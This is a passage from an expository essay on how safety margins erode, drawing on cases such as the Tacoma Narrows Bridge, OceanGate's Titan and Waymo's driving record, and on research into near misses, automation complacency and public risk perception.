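Vaughan's history does not explain why margins shrink more often than they grow. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an answer that applies to organizations in general. He pictured an organization's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if the point crosses one boundary, has more work than its staff can or will do if it crosses another, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

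Managers who watch costs push the organization away from bankruptcy, and workers who look for easier methods push it away from overload. Both groups get quick, clear feedback, since managers see the budget every month and workers know when they are tired. Together, these pressures move the organization towards the accident boundary, and there is usually no signal until someone crosses it. Safety campaigns push back, but they tend to fade while the other pressures continue.

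Backup protections can make the drift harder to notice. If a plant has several barriers against the same accident, a worker who skips one sees no effect, because the others still hold. How close that worker is to an accident then depends on what everyone else has skipped. Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officers assumed that they were shut unless someone reported otherwise, and the ship was low at the bow because the port's ramp did not fit it. Managers had turned down a request for a warning light on the bridge, and none of these people saw the whole situation.

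Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, emphasizes his point that people never follow rules to the letter. Investigators who compare what happened with the rulebook will therefore always find violations, even in organizations that have had no accident, so a violation alone does not show that an organization had little safety margin left.

The model's main weakness is that its boundaries have no units, so nobody can calculate how close a ferry company is to a fatal accident. A company that has run for decades without an accident may have stopped drifting toward one, or it may not have reached it yet. The model is useful for identifying the pressures on an organization, but much less useful for predicting when it will fail.

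### Thirty years between bridge disasters

A whole profession can also drift, over a period longer than most careers. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker compared four famous bridge failures that happened about 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. In each case, they argued, engineers had introduced a type of bridge cautiously, found that it worked, and then built longer, lighter or cheaper versions until one collapsed because of an effect that had not mattered in the early ones.

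The Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows the process. Storms had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used weight, stiff trusses and extra cables to hold his decks steady. Later designers had better theories of how cables and deck share a load, and used them to make decks more slender. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 without a stiffening truss. Its heavy deck kept it steady, but its success encouraged engineers to build slender decks that were also light.

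The first plan for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer of suspension bridges, replaced them with girders 8 feet deep, which made the bridge millions of dollars cheaper. The deck's depth was 1/350 of its main span, compared with 1/168 for the Golden Gate Bridge. A consultant named Theodore Condron questioned how narrow the Tacoma deck was, but accepted the design because of Moisseiff's reputation. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 42 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it tore apart.

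Moisseiff had allowed for the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind, but his profession had used up its margin against twisting. Stiffness and weight had been providing that margin, though few engineers of the time realized it.

The engineer and historian Henry Petroski popularized the pattern and extended it. Several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970, thirty years after Tacoma, and he suggested that the next failure might come around 2000. He thought the interval was about the time it takes for one generation of engineers to retire and for the next to take over its designs without sharing its doubts about them. In June 2000 London's new Millennium Bridge swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed after two days. The cause fits the pattern, since it was a little-known effect of people walking in step with the sway, but the bridge did not fall.

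The thirty-year pattern deserves little confidence. Bridges have failed in every decade, and anyone choosing five failures from such a long list can find many patterns. The explanation is more convincing because it is based on what the designers of each bridge did and wrote.

### Titan

The submersible *Titan*, built by OceanGate, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,840 metres down in the North Atlantic. On 18 June 2023 it imploded during a descent, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The US National Transportation Safety Board and the US Coast Guard each published findings in 2025.

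OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could work at 6,000 metres with a safety factor of 2.25 and last for 10,000 dives, according to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). Such a hull would survive down to 13,500 metres. The table compares the evidence OceanGate gathered with the depth of the wreck. The results for the early models come from slides the US Coast Guard (2024) showed at its public hearing.

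| Evidence | Depth (metres) | Factor at the *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|
| First calculation | failure at 13,200 | 3.4 |
| Four model tests, 2015–16 | failure at 2,753 to 4,465 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Second calculation, 2020 | failure at 7,500 | 2.0 |
| Two model tests, 2020 | failure at 2,800; other test stopped at 2,500 | about 0.7 |
| Pressure test of the final hull, 2021 | survived 4,200 | at least 1.1 |

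The calculated safety margin was comfortable, but physical tests showed almost none. Rush had chosen carbon fibre, which is lighter than steel or titanium. The calculations assumed perfectly regular fibres, but the real hulls had wrinkles and gaps. After the 2020 models failed, OceanGate changed its manufacturing method to reduce the wrinkles but did not build a model with the new method. The only hull it made that way carried passengers. Nobody tested such a hull to destruction or studied how many dives it could survive.

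OceanGate also gave up on certification in 2018. A classification society, an independent body that sets standards for ships, would have reviewed the design and witnessed the tests. Rush called this "too expensive". The company argued publicly that certification could not make a dive safe by itself, because much depends on how the crew operates the vessel. That is true, but it is a reason to check operations as well as the hull. All nine other crewed submersibles that could dive beyond 4,000 metres met a classification society's rules or a military standard.

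Instead of these checks, OceanGate relied on sensors that detected cracking sounds and measured how the hull deformed. Thirty cracking sounds in one dive triggered a yellow warning and fifty a red one, but the count restarted with every dive. The company had based its thresholds on earlier hulls made by other methods, so it could not know what sounds the new hull would make before failing.

On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* came up from its eightieth logged dive, people inside and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a jump in strain. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The submersible reached the *Titanic* twice more that month. OceanGate had plotted strain against time. The NTSB plotted it against depth, which is the standard method, and could clearly see that the hull behaved differently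 near the surface after the bang. It concluded that layers of the hull had begun to separate and that *Titan* should have been taken out of service at once.

The hull then spent the winter in an open car park in Newfoundland. Jalopnik's *Everything OceanGate Did To Doom Titan Submersible* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that OceanGate stored it outdoors to save money. The Coast Guard also linked the company's shortage of money to greater risk for the hull. Earlier expeditions had carried *Titan* on a ship's deck, but in 2023 a ship towed it through the open sea on a platform. OceanGate did not study what frost or pounding waves would do to the hull. The NTSB blames the hull's failure on buckling where the layers had separated, but the Coast Guard, according to Divernet's *'Reckless disregard for safety'*, thinks the glued joint at the front probably failed.

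OceanGate cited past dives as proof of safety, but its total included 49 dives by an earlier hull that it had scrapped after finding a crack. According to the Coast Guard's report, part of which Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces, the final hull made only 11 test dives before its first voyages to the wreck, none below 170 metres. That count excludes two deeper trial dives during the 2021 expedition and the pressure test to 4,200 metres. Surviving a few deep dives does not show that a hull will survive many more. The final hull reached the *Titanic* 13 times, against a design goal of 10,000 dives.

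*Titan* is only partly a case of drift, because much of its safety margin was missing from the start. Rush dismissed a senior employee who had reported visible flaws in the first hull. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) quotes the Coast Guard as accusing him of "falsely claiming substantial safety margins". The drift came later, in the decisions to keep diving after the bang, to leave the hull outdoors and to tow it.

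OceanGate did restore one lost margin. In 2021 it was closing the front dome with four bolts instead of 18 to save time. During a launch the four bolts sheared and the dome fell onto a ramp, injuring nobody, and the company returned to using all 18. The staff could see this failure, unlike the separation of layers inside a wall five inches thick.

### When people spend protection on boldness

People can also use up a margin by taking more risks in response to it, as drivers with better brakes have done by driving faster. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation. Suppose a safety device halves the chance of a crash for anyone who drives as before. If drivers respond by taking risks that raise the chance by half, the result is 0.5 × 1.5, or 75 percent of the original risk, so the device reduces the risk by 25 percent instead of 50. If they take risks that double the chance,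 the risk returns to its original level.

The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that something close to this last case had happened on American roads. Regulators had required seat belts, padded dashboards and other protections in the 1960s. He estimated that drivers had offset nearly all the benefit by driving more dangerously, and that some of the deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians. Later research mostly found a smaller effect. In a 2003 comparison of American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car.

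The evidence for a large effect is better where people gain a lot from taking risks. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. In a Munich trial, drivers of taxis with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers of taxis without them, and had about as many accidents. But most studies of bicycle helmets have found no sign that wearers ride more dangerously.

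James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, proposed in 2000 that people compensate for a protection when they notice it, feel its effect, have something to gain and are free to change their behaviour. These conditions explain most of the differences in how much people compensate. A racing driver meets all four, whereas a commuter with a stronger car door barely knows it is there. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and argued that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to a fixed level they are willing to accept. That can't be right in general, since deaths per mile driven have fallen enormously over the past century.

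Communities and companies compensate too. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White pointed out that flood walls encourage people to build on the land behind them, so that fewer floods get through but each one does more damage. OceanGate's sensors could have added protection to a well-tested hull, but Rush likewise treated them as a reason to dive in one that nobody had tested properly.

### Keeping a margin

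The US Navy has probably the best record of preserving a margin under pressure. Its submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, most likely after a pipe burst at depth. Within months the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers only the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. Builders must have a measurement or test record for each of these parts, not just an engineer's opinion. Only a technical authority separate from the people responsible for cost and schedule can approve a departure from the requirements, and auditors check both groups.

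The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement, and no one could run a controlled trial to isolate the programme's effect. Still, SUBSAFE has lasted for more than sixty years, through many budgets and commanders, and the Columbia board cited it as an example for NASA.

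Each of its rules blocks one way that margins disappear. Requiring records stops people from treating a safe return as evidence of sound condition, and having a separate authority approve exceptions keeps that decision away from the people who save money by them. The narrow scope also helps, since nobody can defend every margin at once.

After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers began testing models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels, which let them measure a margin nobody had noticed before. Rasmussen similarly recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people can see how close they are to it while they can still turn back, which the crew at Chernobyl could not do.

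A written limit protects a margin only if changing it is harder than obeying it. But Brunel was right that fixed rules can outlive their reasons, so organizations need some way to revise them. AI companies that rewrite their own safety policies face the same problem. Much depends on when the rules are reconsidered. NASA could have spent 1985 working out how cold a launch the seals could withstand, but it took up the question the night before a launch, when protecting the crew meant a delay.

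## How people read near misses and long runs without accidents

NASA kept flying shuttles because damaged seals had held on earlier flights, and OceanGate cited past dives as proof that *Titan* was safe. Simple arithmetic shows how much such a record can prove.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on each use. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent, because at any higher rate a run that long would happen less than one time in 20. The run does little to rule out lower rates, since a system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure.

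James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this "rule of three" in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a journal reports no complications. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 6 percent. The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last flight, too few flights to rule out a failure rate of one in nine.

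The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record, not the most likely one. If a new lift has made 100 safe trips, the rule allows a failure rate of up to 3 percent per trip, but nobody who knows how rarely other lifts fail would believe that figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from such background knowledge and updating it with the record, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". An analyst who assumes no background knowledge must still choose how to express that ignorance, and two standard choices give upper bounds of 0.3 and 0.19 percent after the same 1,000 uses without a failure. But background knowledge helps only if the new system resembles the old ones, so it helps least with a new technology.

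*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that combining several of the rule's bounds makes the estimate more pessimistic. If each of ten parts has passed 1,000 tests, each has a bound of 0.3 percent, and adding these gives 3 percent for the whole machine. But a machine that failed 3 percent of the time would almost never have produced ten records without a failure, and the correct bound for the machine is still 0.3 percent.

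A more serious problem is that the rule assumes future uses will be like past ones. The driver who follows half a second behind the next car may have made 1,000 safe trips. If the car in front brakes hard on one trip in 5,000, there is an 82 percent chance that this happened on none of those trips. The trips would then show that hard braking is rare, but provide no evidence about what happens when the car in front does brake hard.

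### How many miles a self-driving car needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

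That was the easiest test because it assumed a perfect record. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, a company would have to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving that they were safer at all. Driving that far would take the same fleet 518 years. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

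Google's project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the same distance as in the 2016 calculation. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, it reports 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. It had about 3 of these serious or fatal crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

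The record does not yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Even if these were the only deaths in 271 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate, regardless of fault, would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and trucks. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately. If its cars prevent 80 percent of deaths, about 600 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer. The estimate of 11 billion miles was so large because it assumed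 a small improvement.

Outside researchers broadly agree with Waymo's own figures. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police, which left 64 crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives this as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own estimate.

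Both comparisons treat each mile as a separate trial. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but the cars in a fleet share software and can fail together. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, had announced more than 118 million driverless miles when its cars seemed to shut down all over Wuhan at the beginning of April 2026. Some stopped on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes appeared to follow. A long record of separate trips is weak evidence about the chance of such a failure. Waymo also changes its software regularly, so many of its miles were driven with older versions. It leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too little on them.

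Waymo gathered most of its evidence while carrying passengers rather than in tests beforehand. It could do this because any single crash threatened at most a few people, and engineers could correct the cars along the way.

### What a near miss should teach

Crash statistics also leave out near misses. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came down the ramp and steered around it. The next driver, in a Honda, hit a pickup truck in the neighbouring lane, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Its two occupants complained of back pain. If the Honda's driver had also found a gap, Understanding AI would have had no crash report to read, even though the Waymo would have been stopped in the same dangerous place.

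A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Even though it hurt nobody, it should often raise the estimated danger. Suppose a tank at a chemical plant nearly overflows because a gauge has stuck, and a worker who happens to walk past switches off the pump. Before this, the manager thought there was a 10 percent chance that the plant was badly maintained.

| | Well-maintained plant | Badly maintained plant |
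|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near miss in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of a serious spill in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Before the near miss, the estimated chance of a spill was 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900 a year. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the near miss. The probability of poor maintenance rises to (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 69 percent, and the estimated chance of a spill rises to about 1 in 144. The manager should now consider a spill roughly six times as likely. A year without a near miss would have lowered the estimate only slightly, to about 1 in 1,100.

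The result depends on near misses being much more common at bad plants than at good ones. This is hard to check because investigators rarely count near misses at plants that never had an accident. If near misses were equally common at good plants, the stuck gauge would not be evidence that a plant is bad.

A near miss can also be good news. The yearly risk is the number of times a year that something challenges a system, multiplied by the chance that the system fails each time, and a near miss is evidence about both. Suppose a town knows how often its river floods but not whether its new flood wall is sound. A sound wall would hold back 99 floods in 100, a poor one would hold back half, and the two are equally likely. If a flood comes and the wall holds, the chance that it will fail in the next flood drops from about 25 percent to 17 percent.

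The town should feel safer because the wall worked as designed and the town already expected floods. If the water had risen far higher than anyone thought possible, the town would also have had reason to expect worse floods. The chemical plant's manager learned that gauges can stick, but gained no reason to trust the plant's defences, because the person who stopped the overflow was there by luck.

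### How people judge near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people draw this distinction. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, a design flaw caused a serious problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the sun at the right angle. In the third, it was facing the wrong way and was lost. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble, and both well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

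In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley put people in charge of a Mars rover. They told them that a severe storm was 95 percent likely and that driving through one carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking a wheel. Everyone saw the same failure data, but half also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that half chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

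These people may have been rational. Someone who doubts the 40 percent figure has good reason to lower it after several safe crossings. But a rover that faced that risk would survive three storms about one time in five, so a few escapes are weak evidence for such a large change. Dillon and Tinsley explain the choice by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Someone can accept the stated odds and still find them less frightening after a lucky escape.

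The effect of a near miss depends on whether people see it as a disaster that did not occur or one that almost did. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) pointed to a 2012 follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which covered hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who read that their home had come through earlier storms undamaged became less willing to protect themselves from the next one. When the story also mentioned that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, which could easily have had someone in it, people took more precautions.

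Research suggests that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace-safety specialists, calls this research "unequivocal", which is too strong because much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers who asked people to imagine a situation. Some support comes from real decisions. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite 1970s field data suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more inclined to let their insurance lapse, though some may have just wanted to save the premium.

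### Judging a decision by its result

The lucky spacecraft manager benefited from outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their cases, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. Twenty students rated decisions of this kind on a seven-point scale, sometimes after reading that the patient recovered and sometimes that he died. They rated the same decision as better when he recovered, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions.

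Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment online in 2023 with 692 people and found the bias again, even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Observers can learn something from a result when they don't know how careful the decision-maker was, because careless people have more accidents. Baron and Hershey ruled out this reason for judging by results by telling every participant the odds. Few employers know the odds so exactly, and a manager who cuts a safety margin without having an accident will usually look competent.

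Most people never see the odds of the hazards they live with. They learn from experience, which makes rare dangers easy to overlook. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered students a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 1 in 10 chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took it. Others weren't told the odds, but could press buttons to draw as many sample outcomes as they liked before making the real choice. Of these, 72 percent took the gamble.

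The students had stopped sampling early, typically after about 15 draws shared between the two options. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss. The students' problem was more that they collected too little evidence than that they misread it. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig confirmed the difference across many experiments, but found that it averaged only about 10 percentage points and that small samples accounted for much of it.

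More personal experience hardly helps people judge a very rare hazard. If a mistake kills one time in 100,000, someone who makes it every working day for 40 years has about a 90 percent chance of surviving. After such a career, a sensible person could conclude that the rule against the mistake was pointless.

### When reliability makes people stop checking

After a long run without trouble, people also check a machine less carefully because it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* illustrates this with three imaginary cars. The first makes the right decision 99 percent of the time, so its driver has to grab the wheel daily and stays alert. The second is always right and needs no supervision. The third falls between them. It is right 99.99 percent of the time and would crash about once in 100 days without help, so its driver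 relaxes, gets out of practice, and is not ready when the car makes a mistake.

The number of crashes depends on how often the machine fails and how often its user misses the failure. A machine that fails less often can therefore crash more if its user misses a larger share of the failures.

| Car | Software fails | Driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 trip in 10 | 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 trip in 10,000 |
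| Good | 1 trip in 1,000 | 1 failure in 2 | 1 trip in 2,000 |
| Excellent | 1 trip in 1,000,000 | every failure | 1 trip in 1,000,000 |

The good car fails one-hundredth as often as the poor one but crashes five times as often. Nobody has to watch the excellent car. An engineer who improves the software from poor to good removes most of the failures but also, unintentionally, nearly all of the protection the driver provided.

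In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how well people monitor an automatic system. They had 24 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while the system looked after the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it kept changing. They caught nearly all the failures when watching the engines was their only job.

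In that experiment, people monitored a consistently mediocre system about as poorly as a consistently good one, so the rarity of failures is not the only cause of poor monitoring. But later work by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo, using much more reliable systems, found that people monitored less well as the machine's reliability increased. Neither experiment shows that overall safety got worse, because a more reliable machine also has fewer failures for people to miss.

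The clearest case of failed supervision on the road is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she crossed the street with a bicycle, while the employee who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone. Professional supervisors still struggle with this task. Understanding AI reports that in January 2026, a May Mobility safety driver in Atlanta fell asleep with his hand resting on the wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. IIHS notes that systems sold to ordinary drivers, which steer and brake but require constant supervision, lead to both attention fatigue and too much trust. Waymo's record doesn't show that those systems are safe, because its cars have no driver to supervise them.

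AI assistance in office work can have a similar effect. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time for some recruiters and about 75 percent for others. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI, who kept thinking for themselves.

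People who stop doing a task may also lose the skill they would need to take over. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, and a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they might not notice until they had to work without the AI.

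Telling people to pay attention does little, because attention fades when nothing happens. Airports use a better method. Their scanners occasionally insert a false image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, then display a message that it was a test. Screeners see threats often enough to keep looking, and supervisors learn how many they miss without waiting for a real one. The method works only for threats that someone has thought to include.

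## How the public judges technological hazards it cannot inspect

Most people cannot check the machines and structures they depend on. Drivers crossed the Morandi Bridge in Genoa for almost 51 years before it collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people. The steel cables that held up the deck were encased in concrete, so nobody on the road could see them corroding. Airline passengers likewise don't know how much load a wing is carrying or how much it can bear.

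People who cannot inspect a bridge judge it by whether it has ever had trouble, whether they are used to it, and whether they trust its builders and the officials who inspect it. A clean record proves little about rare failures, and familiarity mostly shows that a system works under ordinary conditions. Trust can be a better guide, because an inspector may know how much safety margin is left.

*Public Perception of Risk* (Eiser, 2004), a review for the British government, says that trust in the people who control a risk depends on how competent and honest they seem and whether they appear to share the public's aims. Two passengers who accept the same accident figures may therefore still disagree about an airline, because only one believes it reports its faults. Experts who seem to have a financial or political interest in the answer lose trust even if they are right.

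Trust is easier to lose than to gain. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students how news stories about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in it, and bad news changed their trust much more than good news did. This makes sense for people who cannot inspect the plant, because uneventful days are common even at badly run plants, but well-run plants rarely falsify inspection reports.

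Fear is also harder to correct than confidence. Eiser points out that someone who avoids a hazard never learns whether the fear was justified, while someone who accepts it gets some feedback. That feedback can mislead, especially when the harm comes late. A smoker enjoys each cigarette immediately but may not fall ill for thirty years.

### Looking for acceptable risk in accident records

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out, without asking people, how much risk they accept. For each of several activities, he estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He assumed that accident records reveal which risks society has accepted, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions.

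Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

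*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his formulas did not hold. In the best-fitting curve for voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, so twice the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk. The involuntary curve was based on only four points: cars, airliners, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, and twice the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depended on the level of benefit.

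The benefit estimates were no more reliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the economic output of the utilities. They claimed only that a reasonable change of method could move a data point a long way, not that their figure was better. They still thought control and choice matter to people, but considered any exact ratio speculative.

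Starr's method also assumes that people have agreed to the risks they live with. But a family downwind of a power station may not know about the risk, or may be unable to afford to move.

Even perfect records would not show the safety margin. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used this as a standard for nuclear plants. An average of four deaths a year can mean four deaths every year, or one accident in 1,000 years that kills 4,000 people. The first figure is a count, while the second, like the figure for the town's dam, is a calculation that may be wrong.

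### Asking people what they fear

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk from each would be acceptable.

The members thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts the idea that society had already settled on acceptable levels. They also saw little connection between how risky something was and how beneficial it was. But they said they would accept more risk from things with greater benefits, so Starr may have been right about what people want but wrong to look for it in the accident records.

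The League members also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether scientists understand it and whether it could kill many people at once. The ratings fell into two broad groups, which helped predict how much risk people would accept in return for a benefit.

Slovic summarized this research in a 1987 article in *Science*, which included ratings of 81 hazards. He described two groups of qualities. The first, "dread", is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair to those who bear the risk. The second, "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles scored low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

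League members and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 original items. A small group of experts ranked it twentieth and cars first. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year.

When Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked for estimates in 1979, League members thought nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, so the explanation is not that they overestimated how many people it was killing. They were thinking of a bad year, in which many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths. A 1975 government study had estimated about 3,300 early deaths in the worst accident it considered.

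Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal. A train crash may kill dozens without changing how people view trains, because they already know that trains sometimes crash. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it suggested that engineers understood their reactors less well than they had claimed. It led to costly new rules for the whole industry. The manager of the chemical plant with the stuck gauge had a similar reason to worry about an event that hurt no one.

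### What dread has to do with margins

In these studies, researchers asked people about dread, control and novelty, but never about safety margins, such as how large an error a reactor or an aircraft could absorb before it failed. Any connection between their findings and margins is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some of these qualities than for others.

| What people react to | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
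|---|---|---|
| The technology is new or poorly understood | The estimated risk may be wrong | Designers may have added a large margin because it is new |
| It could kill many people at once | There may be little room to recover | A strong dam and a weak one threaten the same town |
| The user has no control | The user cannot slow down or leave | A pilot may keep a wider margin than a driver would |
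| The harm is delayed | Early trials may give no warning | Some delayed harms are small and well measured |
| The risk falls on the wrong people | Nothing about the margin | A fairer arrangement may be no safer |

Novelty is probably the best clue that a technology lacks a safety margin, because engineers' models are more likely to be wrong where they have little experience. Catastrophic potential is a better guide to how much room there is to recover from a failure, though that room depends on who has to recover. Passengers killed in an airliner crash cannot recover, but the industry survives and learns from the crash.

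The feeling of control is harder to interpret. An uneasy driver, unlike a passenger, can increase the gap to the car ahead from half a second to three seconds. But many drivers don't, and airline passengers benefit from margins that regulators require and mechanics maintain. Drivers may feel in control simply because they can see themselves steering.

The closest evidence is the small British survey about the two bombs, in which many people wanted to avoid the disaster that could more easily happen, even though both were equally likely. To study safety margins, researchers would have to describe two systems with the same estimated chance of failure, explain that only one would stay safe if the estimate were wrong, and ask people which they would rather use and how much more they would pay for it.

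### Rival rationality or ordinary mistakes

Slovic believes the public's view of risk is in some ways richer than the experts'. A death count doesn't show whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them, or whether a thousand people died separately or in a single disaster that destroyed a town. People can understand the statistics and still care about these differences. He concludes that experts and the public have "rival rationalities" and should respect each other's insights.

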